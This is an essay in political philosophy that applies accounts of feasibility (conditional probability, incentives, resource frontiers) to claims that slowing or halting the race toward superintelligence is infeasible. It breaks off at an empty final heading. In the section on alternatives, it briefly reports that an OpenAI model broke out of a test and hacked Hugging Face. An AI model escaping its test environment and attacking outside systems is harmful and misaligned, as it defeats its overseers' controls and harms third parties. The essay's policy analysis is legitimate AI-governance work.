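# Degrees of Political Feasibility and the Weighing of Unlikely Alternatives to Risky AI

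## How claims of infeasibility support the case for risky AI

In political philosophy, an outcome is feasible if some person or group could bring it about. *Political Feasibility*, the paper by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith that set off much of the recent debate, starts from roughly that idea. Feasibility is separate from whether the outcome would be good, and critics of ambitious proposals have long relied on the difference. John Stuart Mill rejected direct democracy for any community bigger than a small town because the citizens could not all take part in public business. Critics of anarchism and communism often grant that the ideal is attractive but deny that anyone could achieve it.

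The same objection now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, and some of the people who run them think it could end in disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects their statements. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation's existence, and has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. He has also said that a pause is not possible, because foreign adversaries would carry on and the holders of trillions of dollars of capital would oppose it.

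### The necessity claim

Written out, the reasoning looks like this:

1. People may impose a catastrophic risk on others for the sake of some end only if no less risky feasible alternative would serve the same end.
2. The less risky alternatives to racing towards advanced AI are infeasible.
3. So the developers of advanced AI may take the risk.

We can call this the necessity claim. The conclusion does not quite follow, because premise 1 gives only a necessary condition. A surgeon may not perform a deadly operation to remove a freckle, even if there is no safer way to remove it. The defender must also hold that the end is important enough to justify a risk of this size.

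Defenders of risky AI expect it to cure diseases, bring very fast economic growth and protect us from other dangers. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and "mirror life" (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) among the dangers AI could save us from. If AI would lower those risks, going without it is a gamble too. Anthropic adds a geopolitical goal, arguing that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules for it.

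Even if we grant all of that, the argument still depends mostly on premise 2, because the leading alternatives are slower routes to much the same end. Alexander's essay introduces *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in July 2026. *Plan A* aims for superintelligence to arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, thinks the slow route could still bring a cure for cancer by 2035. Pointing to larger benefits from superintelligence therefore does little to favour the race, since the slowdown would bring most of the same benefits later and more safely. The defender can argue that the delay itself would do too much harm, but that is a different argument and requires a comparison of risks. Those who claim the race is necessary avoid that comparison by treating the slow route as infeasible.

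Southwood's *The feasibility issue* points out that we usually treat feasibility as a condition for considering an option at all in practical deliberation. An option with serious drawbacks is still compared with the others, but an infeasible one is excluded without anyone having to show that it is worse. Southwood warns that plans ignoring real limits on institutions and motives can end in catastrophe, and that misguided ideas about feasibility can become apologies for the status quo.

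### The alternatives, from a six-week delay to a global halt

The least ambitious alternative is for one developer to slow down, which requires only a decision by its management and has already happened. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what its makers intend) and the security around it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI had also stopped training for a while after one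 of its models broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A slowdown by one laboratory is plainly feasible, since Anthropic has slowed before. If this alternative fails to undermine the necessity claim, that is because it does too little to reduce the risk. A summary from Fudan University reports Anthropic's view that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, because competitors would move ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after Anthropic's earlier slowdown that the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause, which are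 that all the leading laboratories take part and that they can credibly show they have slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the company's call was genuine.

The next proposals concern domestic regulation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability appear within a jurisdiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, gave a tentative example in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The leading companies spend perhaps half of their computing budget on research and training. A law could require them to cut that share to 20 per cent and spend the other 80 per cent on serving customers, which Kokotajlo guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Amodei also wants legislation. Mowshowitz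 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles Amodei proposes, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

A measure of this kind would require a legislature willing to act and officials able to see what the companies do with their chips. It would also have to come quickly, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello. The usual objection, though, is that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Kokotajlo is less worried because he thinks Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese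 too. The two views are partly compatible, because copying helps a follower catch up with a leader that has stopped but helps much less with overtaking it.

The third alternative, *Plan A*, requires two rival governments to act together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, which other countries would later join. The two would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres open to inspectors from the other side. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts, and use AIs of that level to work on alignment before going further. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. If the deal collapsed, each side would be able to destroy the data centres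 that the other had built under it, so that the race could not restart faster than before. The group recommends the plan but puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

The most ambitious proposal is a global halt. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft agreement in November 2025. It sets its limits by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

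| Size of training run | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Free |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would forbid new training even on that scale. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. They would press holdouts with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for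 authoritarian abuse. They think the design would work technically if governments adopted it now, but say the political will does not exist.

### What "infeasible" can mean

Whether premise 2 is true of these proposals depends on what "infeasible" means. An everyday example helps separate the possible meanings. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) imagines a vineyard whose grapes need picking before they go bad.

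An action can be feasible without being worth doing. If the only people available to pick the grapes live several countries away, flying them in is feasible but probably a waste of money. Political arguments often blur this distinction. Guillery observes in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy* that people who call a proposal infeasible often mean that it is infeasible together with something else they value. Most critics of anarchism, for example, accept that a state could disappear but doubt that people would then be safe. Similarly, the United States could impose a pause, but critics doubt that it could do so and keep its lead over China. Their objection concerns what the country would lose by pausing, so by Southwood's reasoning the pause remains an option.

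Feasibility also depends on who is acting. One person cannot clear the vineyard in time, but a fruit-pickers' union can. A crowd as large as the union may still fail if its members have no way of making decisions together. Lawford-Smith therefore counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not uncoordinated collections of people. The AI companies are currently much like the crowd. Each can truthfully say that it cannot end the race alone, but it doesn't follow that the companies together, or the governments above them, could not. Crowds can also organise, much as someone who speaks no Portuguese can, in Lawford-Smith's example, enrol in a class today and become able to speak it later. Southwood thinks that many of the most important feasibility questions in politics are about whether a disunited set of people could become a group that can act together.

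Feasibility can be a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree. If a harvest is feasible whenever someone has any chance of bringing it in, it is feasible both for a lone picker with a one-in-a-million chance and for a union that is almost sure to succeed. Lawford-Smith thinks such a yes-or-no verdict is nearly useless in politics. She prefers to rank options by how feasible they are, measured by the chance that the relevant action would succeed. The ranking is then one consideration among several in deciding what to do.

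Gilabert and Lawford-Smith connect the two uses to two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule out any proposal that conflicts with them. The rate at which grapes rot is a hard constraint because biology sets it and persuasion cannot change it. The union's wage demands and its habit of taking August off are soft constraints. Like other economic, institutional and cultural facts, they make success less likely but can change, so they affect only how feasible the harvest is.

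The main obstacles to a restraint agreement are soft by this test. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that states could verify a slowdown with existing methods, by placing human inspectors inside the laboratories, if they had the will. A Semafor columnist likewise compared *Plan A* to a fairy tale because politicians would have to set aside self-interest and greed. Such complaints may well be right, but they support only the premise that the alternatives are unlikely, and the necessity claim needs a stronger one. Its defenders still have to explain why an unlikely alternative may be treated as no alternative.

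On Guillery's view, neither side can rely on the division between hard and soft, because any place to draw the line is somewhat arbitrary. Facts range from very easy to very hard to change, and the meaning of "feasible" depends on which facts a speaker holds fixed. Nothing in human nature prevents proportional representation in Britain, for example, but it looks out of reach if we hold fixed the large parties that benefit from the present voting system. Similarly, a treaty on AI is probably infeasible if we hold fixed today's leaders and their present beliefs, but it may not be if those can change. On Guillery's account, someone who asserts premise 2 therefore has to say which facts they are holding fixed and why those are the right ones for deciding whether to impose a catastrophic risk.

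### Reaching an outcome and keeping it

G. A. Cohen (2009), in *Why Not Socialism?*, uses a camping trip to illustrate one more ambiguity. Friends who camp together share their equipment and chores, and most people would hate to run the trip as a market. Cohen divides the question of whether a whole society could live that way into two. The first is whether we can get to such a society from where we are, with our current interests and habits. The second is whether it would work and be stable if we could set it up. Philosophers call these accessibility and stability.

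An outcome can be achievable without being stable. You can balance a spinning top on its point, for example, but it won't stay there. An outcome can also be stable but unachievable, though this is harder to picture. Guillery gives the example of anarchism. Human nature might block every route to a stateless society but still allow one that already existed to survive.

Several arms control agreements have been accessible but unstable, in that governments managed to reach them but not to keep them going. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A pause by a single AI developer is also unstable, because it is easy to begin but gets harder to keep up as rivals close in. *Plan A* expects its own deal to come under strain, which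 is partly why it aims to finish the work the deal makes possible within a decade or two. Critics who say China would never sign therefore need different evidence from those who say it would cheat. The first objection is about access and depends on what Chinese leaders now want and believe, while the second is about stability and depends on what each side could hide and gain after signing.

Cohen set aside the question of access, but noted that one obstacle was the "enormous practical force of the belief that socialism is infeasible". Such a belief can help make itself true. If officials in Washington are sure that Beijing would refuse a deal, they will not propose one, and the lack of a deal will then look like proof that they were right. Kokotajlo hopes that the effect also runs the other way, and that talking about options now ruled out may help bring them into consideration.

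## The view that feasibility is the chance of success if one tries

The simplest theory of feasibility, which philosophers call the simple probability account, holds that an outcome is feasible to the extent that it is likely to happen. If officials in Washington never propose a deal because they expect Beijing to refuse, a deal is unlikely, so on this account it also has low feasibility.

Policy analysts have long found a similar view useful. In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dror (1969) defined political feasibility partly as a probability distribution for each policy alternative. The distribution depends on the main political actors' intentions and capabilities, and on the pressure of public opinion. Dror proposed estimating it with the Delphi method, which collects forecasts from a panel of experts over several rounds. This definition makes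 sense for an adviser who has to guess which of several bills will pass, because a senator who could support a bill but won't is as much of an obstacle as one who can't.

### Dancing like a chicken

Many philosophers reject the simple account because of an example in David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008). Dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, and nothing prevents you except that you don't want to. But you will almost certainly never do it, so the simple account implies that it is barely feasible. Carey's *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (2025) discusses the example at length.

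In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) give a case with more at stake. A father is so lazy that on Saturday he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter play hockey, although going would not be difficult or require much sacrifice. Brennan and Southwood defend the principle that we ought to do something only if it is feasible for us. Combined with the simple account, this principle has the absurd implication that the father has no duty to go, because his laziness makes going infeasible, and that he would have even fewer duties if he became lazier. Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, makes a similar point about whole societies. If justice could require only what people would willingly do, it would require nothing better of people who were incurably cruel.

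The simple account also fails to distinguish what a government is unwilling to do from what it is unable to do. Southwood compares two options for the Australian government. The government is strongly disposed not to resettle refugees in Australia, but it would succeed if it tried. It would fail to eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tried. A forecaster might give both outcomes the same low probability, although only eradicating drugs is beyond the government's power.

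### Success if one tries

Brennan and Southwood also reject the idea that "feasible" just means "possible". Someone with no medical training could perform a successful brain operation by luck without breaking any law of logic or nature, but we would not call the operation feasible for them. Brennan and Southwood settle on defining feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". Going to the game is feasible for the father because he would very probably get there if he tried, whereas the amateur surgeon would almost certainly fail. The same account applies to organisations, such as the Australian government or Wal-Mart. Brennan and Southwood admit that it may need further amendments, and even that feasibility may turn out to have no interesting analysis. Still, *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) describes conditional probability as the main line of recent work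 on the subject.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests of feasibility, and the second uses the same condition. The first is a yes-or-no test, under which it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome by acting in particular circumstances only if the action is compatible with every hard constraint. The second is a test of degree, under which it is more feasible for X to bring about one outcome than for Y to bring about another if, given the soft constraints, X would be more likely to succeed by trying than Y would.

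The yes-or-no test does not mention trying, and Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, objects that accounts based on mere possibility make heart surgery feasible for an amateur who might get extraordinarily lucky. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that the test concerns intentional action, which takes knowledge and skill. Silva leaves open whether the surgery is strictly infeasible or just has a tiny chance of success. If it has a tiny chance, the test of degree gives it a very low degree of feasibility.

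Lawford-Smith, writing alone, turned the test of degree into a formula:

SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

SF(O) is the "scalar feasibility", or degree of feasibility, of an outcome O. P(O | A) is the probability of O given A, where A is an action in some agent's option set. That set contains everything the agent could do without breaking a hard constraint, and MaxA is the action in it that gives O the best chance. So an outcome's degree of feasibility is its probability given the best action an agent could take to produce it. In the yes-or-no version, an outcome is feasible if some agent has an action for which P(O | A) is greater than zero.

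The formula uses the best action because the result of a poor attempt shows little about feasibility. Staring at a window won't break it, but the window isn't hard to break, since throwing a brick at it will probably work. Similarly, a failed summit is weak evidence that an AI agreement is infeasible if the governments had a better option, such as private talks between their technical experts. The outcome also needs a date, since an agent may acquire new options over time. An agreement by 2040 may be much more feasible than one by 2028.

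This yes-or-no test is so lenient that it excludes almost nothing, which is why Lawford-Smith gives priority to degrees of feasibility. She keeps the test lenient because a strict one would exclude some very good outcomes that we might have achieved, and she uses degrees to distinguish among the outcomes that pass. An outcome with a low degree of feasibility may be worth pursuing because it would be so good, while one that would improve things very little may be worth pursuing only if success is likely.

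Brennan and Southwood's account, by contrast, has a threshold, because the probability of success must be "reasonable". Stemplowska assumes this means at least 50 per cent for the sake of argument but is open to other figures. Chahboun, in *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as ‘conditional probability’*, describes why it is hard to choose one. Suppose you have a one-in-ten chance of surviving a jump from the fifth floor. Jumping seems reasonable if the building is on fire and you have no other way out, but not if you only want to catch the last bus. So either you should sometimes do what is infeasible, or the feasibility of the jump depends on whether there is a fire. Chahboun thinks that defenders of a threshold can escape this dilemma. It does not arise on Lawford-Smith's scale, and it seems more natural to say, as that scale implies, that the jump is 10 per cent feasible in both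 cases and the fire affects only whether a 10 per cent chance is worth taking.

### What counts as trying

Hamlin suggests that many of the conditional account's difficulties reappear when we ask what counts as "trying". Lawford-Smith treats trying as a mental act, roughly choosing or willing to do something. Estlund adds that the agent must not give up. Stemplowska likewise assumes a sustained attempt, so stopping too early is not evidence of inability. For example, someone who drops Portuguese after one lesson has not shown that they could never have learned it.

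By this standard, a president who gives a speech in favour of talks has not yet tried to get an AI agreement. A serious attempt would mean making an offer the other side might accept, paying for ways to check compliance, and continuing after the first refusal. But we can't treat every failure as giving up. If we did, trying would guarantee success, and everything would be perfectly feasible. A government that negotiates for ten years and offers all it can has tried, even if it then ends the talks.

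On Lawford-Smith's view, the effort an attempt takes is irrelevant to its degree of feasibility. She imagines that Brett could save his marriage by staging his wife's favourite opera, which would use up all his time and money. This would be very hard, but he has the time and money, so it is among his options. Its degree of feasibility depends only on how likely it is to work. Betting all your money on black at a casino is very easy, but it is not an especially feasible way to double your money because you will lose slightly more than half the time. An agreement may therefore be highly feasible even if it would be very expensive for a government and make it much less popular.

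Lawford-Smith leaves the agent's own motivation out of feasibility mainly because she does not want to let people "off the moral hook". Silva objects that this is the wrong kind of reason, because Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as independent of an outcome's desirability and so cannot decide what feasibility is by asking whom we want to blame. Silva prefers to start from a theory of ability on which you can do something if you would do it were you to try. We can then leave out the agent's own motivation without appealing to morality, because lacking motivation does not in itself make someone unable to act.

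### Ten per cent likely but fifty per cent feasible

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two accounts can be. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the governments concerned will seriously try for an agreement to restrain AI. If they do try, they have a 50 per cent chance of success. If they don't, there will be no agreement, since nobody concludes a treaty by accident. Then:

P(agreement) = P(try) × P(agreement | try) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

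The agreement is 10 per cent feasible on the simple account, because it is 10 per cent likely, but 50 per cent feasible on the conditional account.

A critic who says that a pause will never happen is usually talking about something like the 10 per cent overall chance of success, and so is a forecaster. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 5 to 20 per cent for something like *Plan A* is a forecast of what will happen, so it already includes the chance that governments never make a serious attempt. The complaint that politicians are too selfish to slow down is about the 20 per cent chance that they try, while the argument that inspectors could never find a hidden data centre is about the 50 per cent chance of success if they do.

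We cannot tell from the forecast alone how feasible the agreement is. Suppose the governments were certain to try but had only a 10 per cent chance of success. An agreement would be as likely as before, but now it would be only 10 per cent feasible. Anyone who infers that an agreement is infeasible because it is unlikely has to show that the probability is low because the task is difficult. If it is low mostly because the governments are unwilling to try, the inference is mistaken in the same way as concluding that you are unable to dance like a chicken because you are unwilling to.

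The 10 per cent is still useful for some purposes. Carey argues that we use judgements of feasibility in several ways and that the conditional account suits only some of them. It helps us decide whom to blame, since not wanting to do something is rarely an excuse, but it is a poor guide to what people will do. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and know that voters will respond to its financial cost but not to appeals to human dignity. The voters could respond to dignity, and perhaps we should blame them if they don't, but the activists would be foolish to plan their campaign on the assumption that they will. Likewise, a charity deciding whether to fund a campaign for an AI treaty needs to know how likely governments are to listen.

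Governments themselves, however, cannot sensibly decide against seeking an agreement because they probably won't seek one. Carey does allow that people can have good reason to forecast their own motivation, for example when they know they tend to abandon demanding projects. A government that expects its successor to drop the negotiations has a similar reason.

A forecast of the form "if governments try, they will succeed half the time" may also overstate what an attempt would achieve now. Governments might be most likely to try just after a frightening accident, when the public is alarmed and their rivals are too. In that case, 50 per cent may be the chance of success in the futures where governments do try, most of which contain an accident. If the same governments tried tomorrow, without an accident, their chance might be only 15 per cent, and that is the relevant figure for a government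 deciding what to do tomorrow. Lawford-Smith notes that conditional probabilities have caused various problems in decision theory, and says that she could replace hers with a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if the agent acted. Southwood already states the account that way.

### People who cannot bring themselves to try

The conditional account assumes that the agent tries, but some people seem unable to. Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, discuss two well-known cases. Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they looked like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to. Susan Wolf imagined a woman, attacked on a dark street, who would scream if she chose to but is too frightened even to consider it. The conditional account implies that Lehrer can take the sweet and that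 the woman can scream. In a similar example from Southwood, the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish. He could easily rescue someone drowning among harmless jellyfish if he could make himself enter the water.

Kadri Vihvelin replies that the woman can scream, because she knows how to and doesn't have laryngitis. According to Vihvelin, the woman lacks the ability to bring herself to scream, and we find the example puzzling because we confuse the two abilities. Southwood and Gilabert answer by asking what "bringing oneself" to do something means.

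Trying might mean acting on a choice reached by deliberating. Vihvelin would then be right that the woman may be able to scream, since she might do so spontaneously. But the conditional account would have to define ability in terms of deliberate choice, and that definition fails in other cases. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through the door, you may well be able to catch it, even though you would miss it if you stopped to deliberate.

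Alternatively, "bringing oneself" might mean acting on any choice, however quick. This reading accounts for the cricket ball case. But nobody can act intentionally without choosing in this broad sense, so a woman who cannot choose to scream has no way to scream intentionally. It is then hard to see what Vihvelin means by saying that she is able to scream.

I think the objection succeeds against the conditional account as a complete theory of ability. Kearl and Wallace similarly think that more recent theories of this type take for granted the ability to perform simple actions and so cannot explain it. But the account may still work for most of politics. Estlund sets "clinical" cases aside, and Southwood and Gilabert suggest restricting the analysis to actions the agent can will. Silva thinks political philosophers lose very little by such restrictions. If most heroin addicts can find the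 motivation to stop without clinical help, a voter can surely try not to vote for a racist. Silva accepts that sheer panic may leave someone unable to try, but such moments are rare and seldom bear on social questions. Schwarz doubts that even phobias make actions impossible, because phobias come in degrees, as we would expect if they only made actions harder.

A government that refuses to negotiate over AI is quite different from Wolf's victim. Its leaders usually have months to deliberate, and they decide that they would lose too much by agreeing. An agreement might lose them their jobs, but they are still able to try. Silva likewise says that American legislators can vote for a healthcare bill even if they would lose their seats by doing so.

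### Obstacles that stop anyone from trying

David Wiens, who has his own theory of feasibility based on limited resources, raises an objection that matters more for politics. If we assume that the relevant agents try, we ignore whatever prevents them from trying, which is often what ordinary judgements of feasibility are about. For example, a party might never nominate anyone who would consider an AI treaty, or the companies that would lose money from one might have enough influence to keep it off the agenda. A person who calls the treaty infeasible for these reasons is pointing to real obstacles, which the conditional account seems to leave out.

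Lawford-Smith answers that we set aside only the agent's own motivation. Other people's motives are part of the situation in which the agent acts, so they count as soft constraints. In her example, Kim Jong-un could lift North Korea's restrictions on emigration if he chose to, so lifting them is highly feasible for him. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim, and he is not going to change his mind soon. The same reasoning applies to the obstacles to an AI treaty. When we ask what is feasible for a president, we assume that the president tries, but when we ask what is feasible for a campaign group, the president's reluctance is one of the main things that lower its chance of success.

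This answer is less satisfactory when the obstacles are inside the agent. A government contains ministries, parties and often a legislature that can refuse to ratify what the leader has signed. If we assume that the United States as a whole tries, we seem to assume that the Senate goes along, though getting its agreement may be the hardest part. If we assume only that the president tries, the Senate's resistance is again a soft constraint, and the degree of feasibility falls. Neither figure is wrong, because each is the chance of success for a different agent. Brennan and Southwood warn that people who say "we ought to" do something often have a narrower group in mind, and they insist that the agent who ought to act be the same as the agent for whom the action is feasible. Someone who says that "we" could slow AI down should therefore say who "we" are.

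### Groups with no single will

Two rival governments are harder to treat as one agent than the branches of a single government. Stemplowska's example of what can go wrong is everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. If everyone tried, nearly everyone would succeed, so on the conditional account this is highly feasible, and even more feasible than a football team's plan for scoring a goal, which may fail however hard the players try. The account would also seem to favour universal kindness over reform of the UN's peacekeeping force as a route to world peace. That can't be right, because the difficulty with universal kindness is getting everyone to try, and the account assumes that they all do.

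Lawford-Smith avoids this by applying the condition "if one tries" only to agents, and an unorganised crowd like the population of the Earth is not an agent. We can ask how likely everyone would be to touch their nose if the UN Secretary-General asked them to, but they wouldn't all do it.

The United States and China have no standing procedure for making joint decisions, so they are not a single agent either, and the 50 per cent in the earlier example needs to be reconsidered. Suppose the 20 per cent chance of a serious attempt comes from a 40 per cent chance that the United States tries and a 50 per cent chance that China tries too if the United States does. If both try, their chance of success is 50 per cent.

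| Whose trying we assume | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 10% |
| The United States' | 25% |
| Both governments' | 50% |

On Lawford-Smith's version, the feasibility of an agreement for the American government is 25 per cent. That is the chance of an agreement if the American government tries, with China's uncertain willingness counted as a soft constraint. The 50 per cent figure does not measure feasibility for any agent that now exists, but it is still useful because it shows how hard an agreement would be to reach even if both governments wanted one. An advocate of a treaty who tells the American government that success is 50 per cent likely if it tries has left out the chance that China is unwilling.

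The 25 per cent could rise, however, because the formula uses the best action available, and one purpose of diplomacy is to make the other side more willing. If Washington could offer something that raised the chance of a serious Chinese effort from 50 to 80 per cent, the agreement would be 40 per cent feasible for the United States.

Southwood doubts that we can always translate questions about groups into questions about agents. If feasibility applies only to what agents do, claims about what is feasible for a disorganised group are either all false or neither true nor false. We could treat them as claims about the individual members, but each member might be able to play their part even if the members cannot work together. Southwood also suggests that democracy in Equatorial Guinea might be feasible only through the gradual growth of institutions and social norms, with no person or organisation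 able to bring it about. Restraint in AI could conceivably develop in the same way, as engineers and officials in several countries come to regard certain experiments as unacceptable. The conditional account has no obvious way to measure how feasible such a development is.

### Asking what would get them to try

Stemplowska's own proposal, the incentives account, is meant to deal with people who cannot bring themselves to act. She asks whether anything could get the agent to try, instead of assuming that the agent does. In the first version of the account, an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive would lead the agent to attempt it and the agent would be likely to succeed with that incentive in place. The incentive can be one that nobody is able to offer, such as eternal beauty or immortality.

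This gives sensible results in the familiar cases. Enough money would get most people to dance like a chicken, so the dance is feasible for them. It would also get some people to attempt heart surgery, but they would fail. A person usually reaches a point before death from exhaustion at which no reward could keep them awake, and staying awake is then infeasible.

Some people would not commit murder for any incentive because they think it wrong, but that does not make them unable to. Stemplowska therefore adds that an action also counts as feasible if an incentive would have worked on an agent who did not think the action wrong. She developed the account further in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), where she argues that Estlund's version of the conditional account counts too many actions as feasible.

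We can apply the test to Phelps by asking whether he would enter the water if his own child were drowning. If he would, the rescue was feasible all along and he was merely unwilling. If nothing could get him in, it was infeasible. Stemplowska considers the objection that incentives may give people abilities they otherwise lack. She imagines that she ordinarily can't make herself approach a spider, but would do it if her child's happiness depended on it. She concludes that she could have approached it all along and that it was not worth the distress. She borrows Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult but need not be costly to her, whereas kissing a frog is costly but not difficult. She thinks feasibility depends on difficulty. I find this persuasive for ordinary dislikes but less so for severe phobias, where a big enough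 shock might change what a person can do.

AI agreements easily pass the yes-or-no part of the test. Almost any government would negotiate if it had conclusive proof that the next model would kill everyone. So governments that refuse today are unwilling rather than unable, and their refusal does not make an agreement infeasible.

The account has more trouble with degrees. Paying someone to dance like a chicken does not make the dance any easier, but some incentives change the chance of success as well as whether people try. Proof of a coming catastrophe would frighten the American and Chinese governments into making bigger concessions, so it might raise the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent. A favourable trade deal might get both governments to negotiate but leave the chance at 50. Since the account allows any conceivable incentive, it is unclear which of these figures gives the degree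 of feasibility. We could solve this by counting only the incentive's effect on whether the governments try, and holding everything else as it is now. But then the chance of success is the same as on the conditional account, and the two accounts differ only over agents whom no incentive could get to try.

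## The view that feasibility is set by available resources

The conditional account and the incentives account are both meant to keep an agent's unwillingness from making an outcome infeasible. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) does nearly the opposite by treating willingness as a resource that can run short, just as money or steel can.

### Wheat and fish

The idea comes from economics. A production possibility frontier is the boundary of the set of combinations of goods that an economy can produce with its present workers, materials and techniques. Suppose an island has 100 workers, and in a year each of them can either grow two tonnes of wheat or catch one tonne of fish. With everyone at work, the island's output satisfies:

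wheat/2 + fish = 100

The island can produce 100 tonnes of wheat and 50 of fish, which lies on the frontier because it takes all 100 workers. It can also produce 100 of wheat and 30 of fish, which lies inside the frontier because it takes only 80 workers. It can't produce 150 of wheat and 50 of fish together, which would take 125 workers, although it could produce either amount with less of the other good. Hamlin calls goods that an economy can produce together "co-feasible", and suggests that the spare capacity at a point inside the frontier indicates how feasible that point is. If someone invents a net that doubles each worker's catch, the island needs exactly 100 workers for 150 tonnes of wheat and 50 of fish, so the frontier moves outward to include that combination.

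### From goods to politics

Wiens begins by counting more than money, labour and technology as resources. A political reform also needs institutions that can carry it out and people who will support it. Institutional resources depend partly on how many bodies can veto a decision. Motivational resources depend on people's fears, prejudices and incentives, and on social norms.

He then allows some resources to be exchanged for others. A government can use money and administrative effort to change what people want, or use the support it has today to reform institutions so that cooperation is easier later. These exchanges have limits, since no country can turn all its technology into better courts, and whatever it uses for one aim is unavailable for others. A stock of resources is "attainable" if we could reach it from our present stock through the conversions and investments open to us.

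We also have to meet all of an outcome's requirements together. Wiens imagines a reform that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. We might be able to obtain each of these separately but not all four together, just as the island could not have both its wheat and its fish.

He therefore defines an outcome as feasible only if we could obtain enough resources to bring it about.

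Wiens calls this a restricted possibility account, and makes it precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. He describes a world w at a time t by four items:

w_t = ⟨r, v, c, s⟩

Here r is the stock of resources, v is the set of processes that convert one resource into another, c is the set of causal processes by which people use resources to produce outcomes, and s is the social and political situation. We fix all four as they are today. A stock r′ is attainable if v can turn r into r′, and an outcome is feasible only if people could produce it from an attainable stock by the causal processes that now operate. In other words, the outcome must occur in some possible future that starts from the world as it is. We can add a deadline, or require that a particular agent's actions help produce the outcome. Wiens's test is stricter than Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no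 test because it also excludes anything for which we could never assemble the money, institutions or will.

Because the condition is stated with "only if", the test can show that an outcome is infeasible, but passing it does not prove that the outcome is feasible. Southwood points out that in some possible future you win ten lotteries in a single day, and nobody would call that feasible. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* (Wiens 2012), an earlier working paper, treated an attainable stock as enough for feasibility. The published version makes it only one requirement and leaves open what the others are.

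The published version also leaves degrees of feasibility aside. Southwood counts such degrees as a difficulty for accounts based on possibility, because things seem to be either possible or not. On the working paper's ranking, one outcome is less feasible than another to the extent that it strains our present resources more. Lawford-Smith had offered Brett's opera as a counterexample to the idea that feasibility tracks difficulty. The working paper replies that Brett can perform the opera, but that it is not very feasible for him, because getting what he needs in time would strain his resources too much.

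### Obstacles to trying

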